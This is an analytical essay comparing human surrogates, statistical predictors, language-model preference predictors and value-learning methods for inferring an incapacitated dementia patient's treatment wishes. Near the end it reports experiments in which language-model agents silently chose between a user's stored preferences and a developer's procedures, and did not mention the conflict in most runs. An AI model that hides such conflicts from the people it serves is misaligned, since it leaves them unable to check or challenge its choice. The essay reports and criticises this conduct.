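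People also differ in how strictly they want others to follow their instructions. Sehgal, Galbraith and colleagues (1992), in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, interviewed 150 dialysis patients who had capacity. They asked the patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and then how much leeway a doctor and surrogate should have to override that choice in the patient's best interests. The answers were "no leeway" for 39%, "a little" for 19%, "a lot" for 11% and "complete leeway" for 31%.

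So some of these patients meant their instruction as a decision and others as advice, and a surrogate could not tell which from the instruction alone. The patients already depended on a machine to stay alive, and people who don't might answer differently. But the illness the patients had to imagine was close to Anna's.

Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider concluded in *Enough* (2004) that living wills had failed and that public policy should stop promoting them. They argued that for a living will to work, people must write one, decide what they would want in an illness they have never had, and state those wishes clearly. The document must then reach the people making the decision, who must understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider thought most living wills fail at one or more of these stages and recommended appointing a surrogate instead.

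This is persuasive as a criticism of a policy for the whole population, but it applies less to a particular document that has reached the doctors and names the treatment they are considering. The proposed alternative also depends on surrogates knowing what patients want.

### Relatives

Surrogates often don't know what treatment a patient would want. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report their review of 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said whether they would want treatments like resuscitation or a ventilator in imagined situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and their surrogates separately guessed their answers. Across 151 scenarios, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

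Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted the patient's wishes no more accurately than relatives whom state law would have put in charge, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were even worse at guessing. Surrogates making real decisions might also be less than 68% accurate, because they have to take in medical facts while frightened or grieving.

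Accuracy is much the same for dementia and similar conditions. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies of scenarios involving cognitive impairment, with a median accuracy of 71%. In one of these studies, 60 surrogates predicted treatment choices for a state of "permanent confusion". Their accuracy averaged 63%, but ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario. An average is therefore a poor guide to how well Anna's children would predict her wishes about a feeding tube.

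*Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (Ditto, Danks and colleagues, 2001) found that reading a patient's directive did not make surrogates' predictions of the patient's wishes significantly more accurate, even when they also discussed it with the patient. The randomised trial included 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen. The surrogates predicted the patients' wishes about four treatments in nine illnesses. One group did so without a directive. The others first read one that covered either specific medical scenarios or the patient's general values, and some also discussed it with the patient.

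Some smaller studies conflict with this result. In the study of permanent confusion, for example, surrogates were more accurate after hearing the patient discuss values with a researcher. The trial also measured only whether directives help surrogates predict wishes, which is narrower than whether directives are useful. A surrogate who carries out Anna's refusal of tube feeding doesn't have to predict anything. The trial is more relevant when the document doesn't quite fit the situation and the surrogate has to work out what its writer would have said.

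Conversations about end-of-life care may affect surrogates' confidence more than their knowledge. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites earlier research suggesting that these conversations make surrogates less likely to say they don't know what the patient wants, but don't clearly make them more accurate. Anna's son may be quite sure what his mother meant about her friend, but his certainty adds little evidence beyond the memory itself.

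Some surrogates seem to assume that the patient wants what they themselves would want. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in Britain to imagine needing a burdensome treatment to survive. If it failed, they would be left bedbound or unaware. The chance of success fell in steps from 90% to 10%, and at each step they accepted or refused the treatment. They chose for themselves, then for their partner, and also predicted what their partner would choose.

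On average, participants' predictions for their partners matched their own choices. But when they decided for their partners, they accepted treatment at a chance of success about five percentage points lower than they predicted their partners would accept. So they departed from substituted judgment even by their own estimate of what their partners wanted. The researchers didn't question the partners, so the experiment can't show that the predictions were wrong. Couples may well think alike, in which case a person's own preference is a sensible guide to their partner's.

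Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues (2001) found clearer evidence of error by questioning both patients and surrogates. In *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, they report that surrogates' predictions were closer to what the surrogates wanted for themselves than to what the patients wanted. It would therefore be worth asking Anna's son whether he would want a tube himself. If he would, his belief that she would want one is weaker evidence.

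Explicit instructions may make surrogates a little more accurate. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* describes a review in which surrogates were more accurate when researchers told them explicitly to use substituted judgment, and a study in which 78% of surrogates said they thought more about the patient's well-being than about the patient's preferences. Some wrong predictions may come from surrogates who were considering what would be good for the patient rather than what the patient would want.

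### Predictors built from other people's answers

Since relatives are wrong so often, Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could do as well. Surveys show that most Americans would not want to be kept alive if they could never again reason, remember or communicate. The rule therefore predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining those abilities, and would otherwise refuse it. They applied the rule to the scenarios from earlier studies that included enough information. It was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for the surrogates.

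The rule used no information about the individual patient. But the surrogates scored ten points higher on these scenarios than in the full review. The researchers think this is because many of the scenarios were easier, with familiar conditions such as coma. The result doesn't show that the rule would match relatives in harder cases. The rule would be little help with Anna, who still communicates in some ways and remembers her daughter on some days.

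Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version in 2014, called the Patient Preference Predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), they proposed large surveys of people's age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, along with their choices in medical scenarios. A statistical model would find which characteristics go with which choices, and could then estimate how likely a patient with Anna's characteristics would be to refuse a tube.

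*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used more detail about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. But the models predicted only survey answers about one treatment, and resuscitation is more familiar than tube feeding in dementia.

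### Predictors built from the person's own data

A model of this kind predicts Anna's choice from the choices of people like her. Some critics say this fails to respect her as an individual, even when the prediction is correct. In 2024 Earp and colleagues proposed an alternative, called P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would start with a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They would then fine-tune it, training it further on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records or interviews, so that its answers come closer to the ones she would give.

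Earp and colleagues had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype when they wrote their 2026 reply to critics. The project's web page at the National University of Singapore, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The figure means very little without the number of participants, which the page doesn't give.

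Better-documented experiments have used GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people who had had cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments, which differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long-term, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 was given 28 of each patient's choices and predicted the other 20, getting about 70% right.

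GPT-4's accuracy was 53% with five sample choices and 64% with ten, and then levelled off. Guessing between the two options would be right half the time, so GPT-4 learned almost nothing useful from five. The researchers compare the 70% with the accuracy of human surrogates, but the tasks are different. The surrogates judged a relative's wishes from years of acquaintance, while GPT-4 had 28 neatly laid-out examples of almost the same choice. Synthetic patients may also be more predictable than real ones.

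The same group then tested GPT-4 on kidney transplants in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, presented in May 2026. They simulated 605 patients choosing between two kidneys that differed in how long they would work and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 predicted their choices correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80.0% after seeing five. On the cancer task, it had been right 53% of the time after five examples. The model was the same, so the questions and the simulated patients probably explain most of the gap. Since GPT-4 did so well after a single example, much of its accuracy may reflect what most patients would choose, and only a little may come from what it learned about each one.

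Other experiments suggest that language models have trouble with how one person differs from another. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of one person's decisions about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, then had them predict further decisions by that person. The examples barely improved the models' predictions. A small neural network trained separately for each person on the same 20 decisions was right 82.4% of the time, so the examples contained enough information about the individual, but the language models failed to use it.

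A "digital twin", a model given enough data about someone to imitate their answers, may do better than a model given only a few examples. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) tested twins on how people would rate messages meant to help them stop smoking. On a five-point scale, the best twins gave the person's exact rating 45% to 49% of the time. That was better than every other method in the study, and their ratings varied more, as real people's do. But they still missed more than half of the ratings, and rating these messages is much simpler than deciding whether to go on living with dementia.

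### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) that better models would not make personalized patient preference predictors (P4s) useful. If a patient's messages contain statements that bear directly on the decision, the people deciding can read those statements and don't need a model to imitate her. If the messages contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, using patterns from other people's writing. That answer will be no more personal than a population-level prediction, but it may sound like the patient, and her family may believe it for that reason.

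Marchegiani describes Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, she told a close friend in a chat that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the chat is better evidence because it shows when and to whom she expressed this view, and how seriously. Fine-tuning discards most of that context.

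In a harder version of the case, Alice spent years repeating her church's teaching that ending life support is a sin. Recently she told a friend in confidence that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept telling her family the old view because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a P4 to repeat whichever view appears most often in the data. The court in *Conroy* would have looked at how recent and how carefully thought out each statement was, so if Marchegiani is right, a P4 could badly misjudge how much weight each statement deserves.

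Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead of a P4. It would search the patient's records and quote the relevant statements for and against treatment, with dates and links to the originals. The family and doctors would then weigh them. This would expose more of the private lives of the patient and the patient's friends than a P4's one-line answer. It would also leave the family with a difficult choice when the statements conflict, but Marchegiani regards that as an advantage because the conflict is real and a single confident answer would hide it.

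Earp and colleagues finished their paper before hers came out, but it answers several related objections. Critics had warned that a P4 might default to the majority view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on how developers fine-tune the model and that only testing can settle it. They also suggest that a P4 could explain its predictions, for instance by citing a dated email in which the patient said he would never want to live in a certain condition. That would help, but language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist, so somebody would have to find the email and read it. Used this way, the P4 would do much the same job as Marchegiani's retriever.

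Marchegiani's dilemma is less convincing when the evidence consists of many weak clues. Someone may never mention feeding tubes but may have turned down two operations, nursed a parent through dementia and complained for years about depending on other people. No single fact settles what they would choose, and a model might combine the facts better than their family could. Marchegiani can reply that the retriever would show the family these facts too, but relatives already know many such facts and are still wrong about a third of the time. Researchers could test whether prediction adds anything by giving one group of relatives the retrieved statements and another group the same statements with a model's prediction.

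Retrieval looks more useful than prediction for Anna. Her surrogate mainly needs to know what she meant by no longer recognising her family, and an old email might show why she chose those words or what she thought about her friend. A predicted 75% chance that she would refuse the tube would not show either.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

It is tempting to put these results in order and conclude that GPT-4 is better than a daughter. The figures do not measure the same thing:

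| Predictor | Task | Whose answers it had to match | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, in the review by Shalowitz and colleagues | Treatment choices in 151 scenarios | 2,595 patients with capacity | 68% |
| General rule, tested by Shalowitz and colleagues | Life-saving treatment in a smaller, easier set of scenarios | Patients from the same studies | 78.5% (surrogates: 78.4%) |
| Models in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | Whether to want resuscitation | 1,811 survey participants | Up to 70.6% |
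| GPT-4, on cancer treatment | One of two treatments | 50 synthetic patients | About 70% |
| GPT-4, on kidney transplants | One of two kidneys | 605 synthetic patients | 80.0% after five examples |
| Digital twins, on smoking messages | One of five ratings | People rating the messages | 45–49% |

Some tasks are easier than others because they have fewer options. A random guess is right half the time with two equally likely options and a fifth of the time with five, so 49% accuracy on the smoking messages may be as impressive as a much higher score on a yes-or-no question.

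The base rate, the share of people who give each answer, can matter even more. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their surrogates predicted the answers correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right more often than the surrogates.

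The researchers used a statistic called kappa to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement, *A*, with the agreement *C* that would arise by chance, given how often each side says yes:

*κ* = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here 97.5% of the surrogates also said yes, so the agreement expected by chance, *C*, is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, and *κ* is (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. The 96% accuracy therefore reflects very little knowledge of the individual patients.

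The same problem affects studies of life-prolonging treatment. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* that 69% of 5,373 older Americans would reject all such treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain. Predicting that every respondent would refuse all treatment would therefore be correct for 69% of them. The 68% accuracy figure for relatives comes from different people and scenarios, so this comparison doesn't make it worthless, but readers need a base rate to judge any accuracy figure.

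The reference answers also differ. GPT-4 had to match choices generated from earlier patients' data, while the relatives had to match what a living person said on one day and might not say again. Park, Zou and colleagues allowed for this inconsistency in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), which both Marchegiani and Earp and colleagues discuss. They gave language models transcripts of long interviews and had them predict the interviewees' survey answers. The models matched about 69% of the answers, and the participants matched about 81% of their own when asked again two weeks later. The headline figure of 85% is the first percentage divided by the second, though it is easy to mistake for the share of answers the models got right.

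An accuracy figure also doesn't show which way the mistakes go. Suppose two surrogates each judge correctly for 80 of 100 patients. One refuses treatment for 20 people who wanted it, and the other accepts it for 20 who didn't. Both are 80% accurate, even if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

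## How value learning combines stated and inferred preferences

A surrogate who knows how often each kind of evidence is wrong still needs a way to draw a conclusion when two kinds disagree. Value learning has a formal method for this, which weighs each source by its assumed reliability, as in the grocery example, rather than ranking the sources.

### Bayes' rule for a hidden reward function

Let *θ* stand for a person's reward function, which nobody can observe, *s* for something she said and *a* for something she did. Bayes' rule combines the two:

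*P*(*θ* | *s*, *a*) ∝ *P*(*θ*) × *P*(*s* | *θ*) × *P*(*a* | *θ*)

- *P*(*θ*), the prior, is how likely these preferences were before any evidence came in.
- *P*(*s* | *θ*) is how likely a person with these preferences would be to say what she said.
- *P*(*a* | *θ*) is how likely such a person would be to do what she did.
- *P*(*θ* | *s*, *a*), the posterior, is how likely these preferences are in light of both.

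The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The system computes the right-hand side for every candidate reward function, then scales the results so they add up to one. Multiplying the two likelihoods is valid only if her words give no further information about her actions once her preferences are known.

Designers usually get the likelihoods by assuming a noisily rational chooser, someone who tends to pick what she prefers and makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that she picks option *c* as

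*P*(*c* | *θ*) = exp(*β* × value of *c*) / (sum of exp(*β* × value) over all her options)

The number *β* is her assumed reliability. When *β* is 0, she chooses at random, and as it rises, she picks the best option more consistently. Each source of evidence can have its own *β*.

Suppose the man who told his grocery program to buy no biscuits, and then added them himself on four evenings out of five, either prefers having biscuits or prefers having none. Suppose also that the two are equally likely at the start, and that the preferred option is worth 1 and the other 0. Each evening's choice shifts the odds by a factor of exp(*β*ₐ) towards whatever he chose, so four evenings with biscuits and one without shift them towards biscuits by a factor of exp(3*β*ₐ). His instruction shifts them the other way by a factor of exp(*β*ₛ). The odds that he prefers no biscuits are therefore exp(*β*ₛ − 3*β*ₐ)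 to 1, and the program favours the instruction only if its designers assumed that his words are more than three times as reliable as his choices on this scale. If *β*ₛ is 2, the probability that he prefers no biscuits is 62% when *β*ₐ is 0.5 and 27% when *β*ₐ is 1.

After a second week of the same behaviour, the instruction would need more than six times the reliability, because he gave it only once and each evening adds evidence of the habit. But ten evenings of one habit are not independent pieces of evidence, and a program that treats them as independent will become far too confident. A surrogate could easily make the same error with Anna, who may reach for food three times a day. If the surrogate counted every mouthful separately, the mouthfuls would outweigh her document within a week.

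A designer could make the instruction always prevail by giving it an extremely large *β*. Jeon and colleagues show that the choice then becomes a constraint, which rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better. This is the closest these methods come to treating an instruction as a decision, but it relies on assuming that the person chose without error. A court enforces a valid refusal because the choice was the patient's to make, and does not have to believe that she was infallible.

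### Behaviour, words and the options behind them

Inverse reinforcement learning, the established method for learning from behaviour, observes someone's actions and looks for the reward function that would make them sensible, usually assuming noisy rationality. Its weakness is that people do not always want others to do as they do. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Their method uses demonstrations only for a rough first estimate, then refines it by asking the person to choose between options.

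Jeon and colleagues extend the same reasoning to almost anything a person does. They treat each act as a choice, often an implicit one, and ask what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so she must prefer that it stop now rather than carry on. Someone who says "Do not go into the water" could have told the robot to stay still. Since she didn't, she presumably wants it to go somewhere, even though standing still would obey her words.

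The two questions are also useful for a human surrogate. When Anna reaches for a spoon, her alternatives are to leave it or turn away, and a tube is not among them. At 68 she did choose about tubes, but only among the futures she had in mind. Jeon and colleagues warn that implicit options are risky because an observer can get them wrong and draw the wrong conclusion from a clear act.

### Instructions and the situations their author considered

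A written instruction can also be a poor guide to situations that its author never thought about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies the case where the instruction is a reward function. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function for grass, dirt paths and targets, and it works well on the terrain where she tests it. If the robot then comes to lava, which she never considered, it may drive straight in if it follows the reward function literally.

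The remedy is to treat what she wrote as evidence about what she wanted. The likelihood is

*P*(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × true value of the resulting behaviour *in the situations she considered*)

Where there is no lava, an agent behaves the same whether or not its reward function penalises lava. Alice could have written the same text whether or not she wanted lava penalised, so her text is no evidence about lava, though it is still good evidence about grass. Here *β* is her assumed skill at writing reward functions.

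Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the robots then had to cross maps that were 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when nothing in their sensor readings was labelled as lava. This advantage was harder to get when the designer had written her reward in terms of a classifier's output, because the classifier could mistake lava for something safe.

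A similar legal question is whether a directive fits the patient's circumstances. Anna may have pictured a future in which she knew nobody and was miserable. She could have written her sentence refusing a tube in that future because she dreaded losing her family or because she dreaded misery. The document doesn't show which fear was her reason, and her contentment removes only the fear of misery.

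Inverse reward design gives an instruction less weight whenever a situation differs in a way its author had no reason to consider. Applied literally, this would weaken nearly every directive, since nobody foresees the whole course of an illness. The English exception for unanticipated circumstances is narrower, because it applies only where there is reason to think the circumstances would have affected the decision. The legal test also decides only whether a directive binds, while inverse reward design can reduce an instruction's weight gradually. A surrogate could use the gradual approach when a document no longer binds but still counts as evidence.

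Alice's test maps are on file, but nobody has a record of what Anna imagined at 68, so her surrogate must reconstruct it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) suggests how she could have left a better record. In its method, the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the system looks for one true reward function that would explain them all. Someone writing a directive could state their wishes for several concrete situations, such as being a contented patient who knows her family on some days, instead of writing one sentence to cover every future.

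Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robots choose the route that did best under the worst reward function still consistent with the evidence, because uncertainty about lava was not enough on its own to keep them out of it. This makes a robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including, in the researchers' example, a giant pot of gold. The calculation also needs a reference point for measuring "worst". One they tried was the robot's starting state, which makes a robot with little information stay where it is. Anna's surrogate has no such option, because Anna will die without a tube or enough food by mouth, and the tube is the treatment she refused.

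### When the two sources contradict each other

The sources discussed so far have been imprecise, but their uncertainty has been represented accurately. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers a system that has confidently learned one reward function from a person's words and a conflicting one from her behaviour. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say it to impress her friends, or she may be trying to eat better but giving in when she is tired. Either way, the system's model of at least one source is misspecified.

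Bayes' rule works badly when stated and inferred preferences conflict. One source or the other makes each candidate reward function very improbable, so multiplying the probabilities gives a tiny product for every candidate. Scaling these products to add up to one hides how small they were. The system then assigns a high probability to whichever candidate was least improbable, even though there may be no good evidence for it.

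Their flight example makes the problem concrete. An assistant program must book a flight for Alice, and there are four. She said she wanted the shortest, which gives weights of [−1, −9], meaning that each dollar costs her 1 point and each hour 9. In the past she usually took cheaper flights, which gives [−9, −1]. For the $6 flight of two hours, her words imply a score of −1 × 6 − 9 × 2 = −24. The rest follow in the same way, with the average of the two sets of weights in the last column:

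| Flight | From what she said [−1, −9] | From what she did [−9, −1] | Average [−5, −5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −50 |

An agent that follows her words would choose the one-hour flight, one that follows her behaviour would choose the nine-hour flight, and one that averages the two would choose the five-hour flight. The five-hour flight could be a sensible compromise, but if she was in a hurry this time and meant what she said, it is the third best of the four flights.

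Bayes' rule also produces the average if the designers assume that each source equals the true weights plus random error with a bell-shaped distribution. With the amount of error that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used in their experiments, the posterior gives the five-hour flight about a 92% chance of being the right one and the two-hour flight about 8%. Alice's words and behaviour pointed to two other flights, each of which gets less than one chance in 100,000.

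Even the average is not fully neutral, because it depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying all of someone's weights by the same positive number changes none of her choices, so [−9, −1] and [−1, −0.11] describe the same preferences. But if the program stores the weights inferred from her behaviour in the second form, the average becomes about [−1, −4.6], and the program books the one-hour flight.

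### Staying uncertain in a useful way

Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted a method that would retreat to a wider range of possibilities when sources conflict, without becoming so unsure that the system can do nothing. They set out four desiderata, properties that a good combination should have:

1. **Mixtures of weights.** Each source may be right about some things and wrong about others, so the system should keep every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other. Anna's document might be right about how she regards tubes and wrong about how much she would enjoy her days.
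2. **Intermediate trade-offs.** The truth may lie between the sources. Alice might pay something for a shorter flight, though less than she claimed, and the assistant should keep all four flights open until it has asked her.
3. **Information from agreement.** Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the remaining possibilities should too. Anna's document and her reaching for food give no reason to stop offering food by hand, so a conflict over the tube should not make her carers hesitate about that.
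4. **Balance.** The behaviours that the two sources recommend should have about equal probability, so that one does not win merely because its numbers are larger.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works on behaviour instead of averaging weights. For the flights, it would go like this:

1. Draw a random proportion, say 70%.
2. Simulate a batch of bookings, each of which has a 70% chance of following what Alice said and a 30% chance of following what she did.
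3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find the single reward function that best explains the whole batch, as though one person had made all the bookings.
4. Repeat with new proportions to build up a range of possible reward functions.

The resulting behaviour always lies between the behaviours that the two sources recommend. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that following any reward function in the range is at least as good for the person as following the worse of the two original ones. This guarantee is modest and helps little if both sources are badly wrong. A variant called MIRD-IF ("independent features") simulates behaviour from every mixture of weights as well as from the two original reward functions.

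No method they examined has all four properties in full:

| Method | Mixtures of weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Information from agreement | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the two reward functions | No | No | Only if the sources agree on all behaviour | No |
| Bayes' rule with bell-shaped errors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes, even if they agree on only part of the behaviour | Yes |
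| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if every mixture also agrees | Yes |

A "yes" in the first two columns means only that the method does not rule these possibilities out. It can still give them almost no probability, as in the flights example.

The researchers compared seven methods in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. None of these steps could be undone. In one test, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. MIRD made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. MIRD-IF left the flour alone, in case both sources had overstated their favourite and pasta was best. The researchers count each response as correct under a different criterion. The experiment cannot determine how far to trust two sources that agree in rejecting a third option, so someone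 has to decide.

When both sources favoured cake, the agent made cake under every method except the version of Bayes' rule with bell-shaped errors, which left open the possibility that cake was bad. When one source favoured toast much more strongly than the other favoured cake, simple addition always led the agent to make toast. The agent was least likely to follow the stronger preference under MIRD and MIRD-IF, where it usually made dough and stopped but sometimes did nothing. The researchers tested the methods on toy problems, mostly with rewards they set by hand, and did not use real people's preferences. The results therefore show how the methods behave but not how often they would correctly identify a person's wishes.

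### A weight that someone has to choose

Many systems simply add the two reward functions. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, did this with a robot that Alice tells to go to a purple door, forgetting to mention the vase in its path. The vase is still intact after she has been walking around the room, so the robot infers that she has been taking care not to break it. The researchers combined this inferred reward with her instruction:

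final reward = inferred reward + *λ* × specified reward

The weight *λ* sets how much the instruction counts, and the agent cannot infer the right value from the room. The researchers tuned it, and they could check the results because they had written Alice's true reward function themselves.

Applied to the flights, with her past behaviour as the inferred reward and her statement as the specified one, the formula can justify any booking:

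| *λ* | Flight booked |
|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | $1, 9 hours |
| 0.14 to 1.43 | $2, 5 hours |
| 1.43 to 4.33 | $6, 2 hours |
| Above 4.33 | $9, 1 hour |

Shah and colleagues also tried a version that looks more principled, using the instruction as the prior and updating it with the state of the room. The choice then becomes how wide to make the prior, based on how far Alice's real preferences are likely to be from her instruction. The two versions performed about equally well, with some evidence that addition was slightly more robust. They note that centring the prior on the instruction is itself doubtful, because people usually give a robot an instruction to change something, while the state of the room mostly reflects what they want to keep.

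Their robot could also misread an absence of evidence. When it knew where Alice had started and the vase stood where she would never have walked, it inferred that she hardly cared about vases and broke the vase. Similarly, Anna's silence about feeding tubes in her last years with capacity means little if nobody raised the subject. Shah and colleagues suggest that when the rewards conflict, combining them may be wrong, and the robot should perhaps tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

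### What behaviour alone cannot show

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can settle how reliable a person's choices are. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour.

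The man with the biscuits could like biscuits and choose them for that reason. He could have no preference and act entirely from habit. He could even dislike biscuits and always do the opposite of what he wants. All three explanations predict the same basket every evening, so watching him for another year would not show which is right. An observer who allowed for every possible planner could not, however it acted, rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

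Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple theories does not rule out the perverse explanation. If a computer program can describe a reasonable pair of planner and reward function, a program of about the same length can describe the pair with both reversed. Explanations with no real psychology in them, such as "he wants to do exactly what he does", are among the shortest. A believable account of someone's biases needs far more detail, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. This part of the argument depends on which programming languages count as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also defend, but do not prove, their conjecture that believable accounts are complex.

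People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes constantly and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that these beliefs did not come from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. An observer who asks the person about her own mistakes still needs such assumptions, because her answer may change with the order of the questions and the observer has to decide how far to trust it.

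In the law of surrogate decision-making, rules about capacity rest on an assumption about which parts of a person's behaviour express her will. A legal system makes such an assumption when it gives force to what Anna wrote at 68 and much less to what she does at 75. Dworkin and Dresser can agree on every fact about how she behaves and still disagree about which behaviour expresses her will. More footage of Anna at mealtimes could show whether she resists a tube, but it would not settle their argument.

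### Language-model agents

In the work from 2017 to 2021, the designer has to write down the weight, so others can dispute it. Agents built on large language models, which use other software to carry out tasks, often have no such number. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the preferences users state are highly informative but usually sparse, so these agents also infer preferences from behaviour. The model then receives both as text, and its training determines how it handles conflicts between them.

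*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tested a language model that had to pick a tool for each request, using a prompt that listed how often the user had preferred each tool. When a request named no tool, the model passed over the user's favourite 61% to 87% of the time, depending on the prompt's wording, even though following the record was about three times as accurate. The researchers then told the model to use any tool the request named and otherwise always the favourite, but it did not follow this ranking reliably. It still passed over the favourite on 68.8% of requests that named no tool. The strict rule also made it worse at obeying requests that did name one, with an accuracy of 89.2%, compared with 96.4% under another wording.

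*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) examines conflicts between a user's stored preferences and a developer's written procedures. In one, the user's record forbids altering a database without approval, while the procedure requires altering it at once if the formats don't match. Across 1,383 runs on three open-weight models (models released for others to run), the agent did not consistently follow either source. On questions of fact and procedure, moving the developer's text closer to the task made the agent follow it more often. In 89% of runs, the agent did not mention the conflict.

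*Position, Role or Label?* (2026), which tested 14 open-weight models and kept the wording of each instruction fixed, also found that position matters. When an operator's instruction conflicted with a later one, each of Alibaba's Qwen models followed the operator's instruction less than half the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed it most of the time when they acted at all.

Ontario law also lets the later of two wishes prevail, but it goes by when the person expressed them, whereas the order in an agent's prompt may only reflect how a program pasted them together. Failing to disclose the conflict is worse, because if an agent acting for Anna found the document and the son's recollection, chose one and reported only its conclusion, her daughter would not know there was anything to challenge. None of these experiments involved a person who could no longer speak for herself, and larger commercial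 models may behave differently. Still, the results are reason enough to require such an agent to show both pieces of evidence before it acts.

### When the principal cannot answer

Nearly all the methods in this literature can resolve a conflict by asking the person. The flight assistant can check with Alice, and the grocery program can ask about the biscuits. Bıyık and colleagues choose questions based on how much the answer would reveal and whether the person can answer them. Nobody can say, for example, whether she would rather merge into traffic at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Misjudging someone's reliability matters less if she can correct the error later.

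Anna cannot do that. Even if her carers show her the tube, her reaction is only more evidence to interpret. She could have answered questions before she lost capacity, and the same principle would have applied to choosing them. A good question is one that people with different reasons for the same instruction would answer differently. For example, her answer to "Would you still refuse if you were content and knew your daughter on some days?" would have been better evidence of her wishes than a second signature.

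The agent must also avoid closing off possibilities too early. Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapt a planning rule that penalizes each action according to how much it would reduce the agent's ability to satisfy the other reward functions that might be true. They apply the penalty to single actions, not whole plans, so the robot can start making dough and needs to stop only when the next step would commit it to cake or toast.

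Anna's carers can offer food by hand, treat any discomfort and search her letters without settling the main question. A time-limited trial of tube feeding also leaves both options open, as long as the surrogate can stop it later. A rule that only protected future options would therefore favour the trial for almost any patient.

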